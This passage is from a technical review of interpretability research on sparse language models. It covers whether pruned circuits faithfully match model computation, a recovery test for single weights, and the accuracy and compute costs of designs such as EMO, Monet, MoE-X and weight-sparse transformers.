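This explanation predicts specific mistakes. Because the signal is an average, a long list should dilute it and make the model close too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the signal and make the model close too many. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Predicting new errors is a much harder test than labelling examples, and none of the expert labels discussed so far has passed such a test.

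### Do the circuits match what the model computes?

A circuit can perform a task differently from how the intact model does. Pruning searches for any small set of nodes that works when everything else is frozen, so it may find a route that the model seldom uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results on tasks in English, such as matching a pronoun to a name, but also presents four lines of evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's true computations.

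Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. A stricter standard requires any two values that an explanation treats as equivalent to be interchangeable, much as in the interchange tests described earlier. Their models meet this standard on some tasks but not others.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows why it helps to test a circuit both by running it alone and by removing it. On 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the model's probability for the next word almost exactly on average. Removing the circuit usually cut that probability to about an eighth or less. For some prompts, though, much of the probability remained, which suggests that the model has other ways to predict the same word.

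Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule f to describe those tokens. To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

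recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

where L₀ is the normal loss, L_∅ is the loss without the weight and L_f is the loss with the weight partly restored. If removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it under the rule brings the loss down to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. A good rule should also have a low recovery when the weight is restored everywhere except where the rule applies. To pass, a rule needed at least 0.75 on the first test and at most 0.25 on the second, and it could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

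In a model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on text that the language model hadn't seen. In a pair of models that Drori trained with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The sparse models are clearly more interpretable by this measure, but most of their nonzero weights still fail. A rule also only describes when a weight matters, not what it does.

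Researchers could apply the same test to experts by removing an expert and restoring it only on tokens that fit its label. This would measure how much of the expert's effect the label accounts for, which is the main uncertainty about labels based on an expert's strongest outputs.

### What the designs cost

So far, the designs that let researchers explain the smallest parts of a model have been the most expensive. The table compares each design with an ordinary model, using the largest model with available results.

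| Design | Size | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | 14 billion parameters, 1 billion active | 0.8 to 1.9 points on four of five benchmark groups, compared with a standard MoE | deleting groups of experts |
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | 0.9 points on average, compared with a dense model of 3.8 billion | deleting groups of experts |
| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | none clear, compared with a standard MoE | probes and labels |
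| Weight-sparse transformer | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model | removing nodes and single weights, predicting errors |

EMO keeps most of the benefit of sparse routing. In shorter training runs of 130 billion tokens, a dense model with the same number of active parameters scored 33.0% on MMLU, compared with 37.5% for a standard MoE model and 38.1% for EMO. Mixture of Wide Experts lost most of a standard MoE model's improvement over a dense one.

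Monet loses a modest amount of accuracy, but its larger drawback is the computation it needs. Developers use MoE models to get more total parameters for the same computation, whereas Monet roughly matches a dense model with the same total number of parameters. It computes all the first halves for every token because this is more efficient than handling each of its many experts separately, so the 1.4-billion-parameter version uses about 8% more computation than its dense counterpart.

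On one collection of web text, the smaller MoE-X model had a higher perplexity than a standard MoE model (19.42 versus 18.36), but the larger one had a lower perplexity (14.78 versus 15.43). Both MoE-X models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models, which had only about two thirds as many active parameters.

Weight-sparse models are inefficient mainly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little work. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Other researchers have used milder sparsity in larger models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million parameters to suggest steps in computer-checked proofs. At most 90% of the weights were set to zero, which leaves about 42 million nonzero weights at the highest sparsity.

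Gao and colleagues propose two ways around the high compute requirements of sparse models. One is to train a small sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. In a preliminary test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

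Another approach is to combine sparse connections with sparse routing. A weight-sparse MoE model could have more connections in total, because each token would use only some of them. Its routing record would show which experts ran, and the few connections inside each expert might show what that expert computed. Gao and colleagues leave this design to future work.
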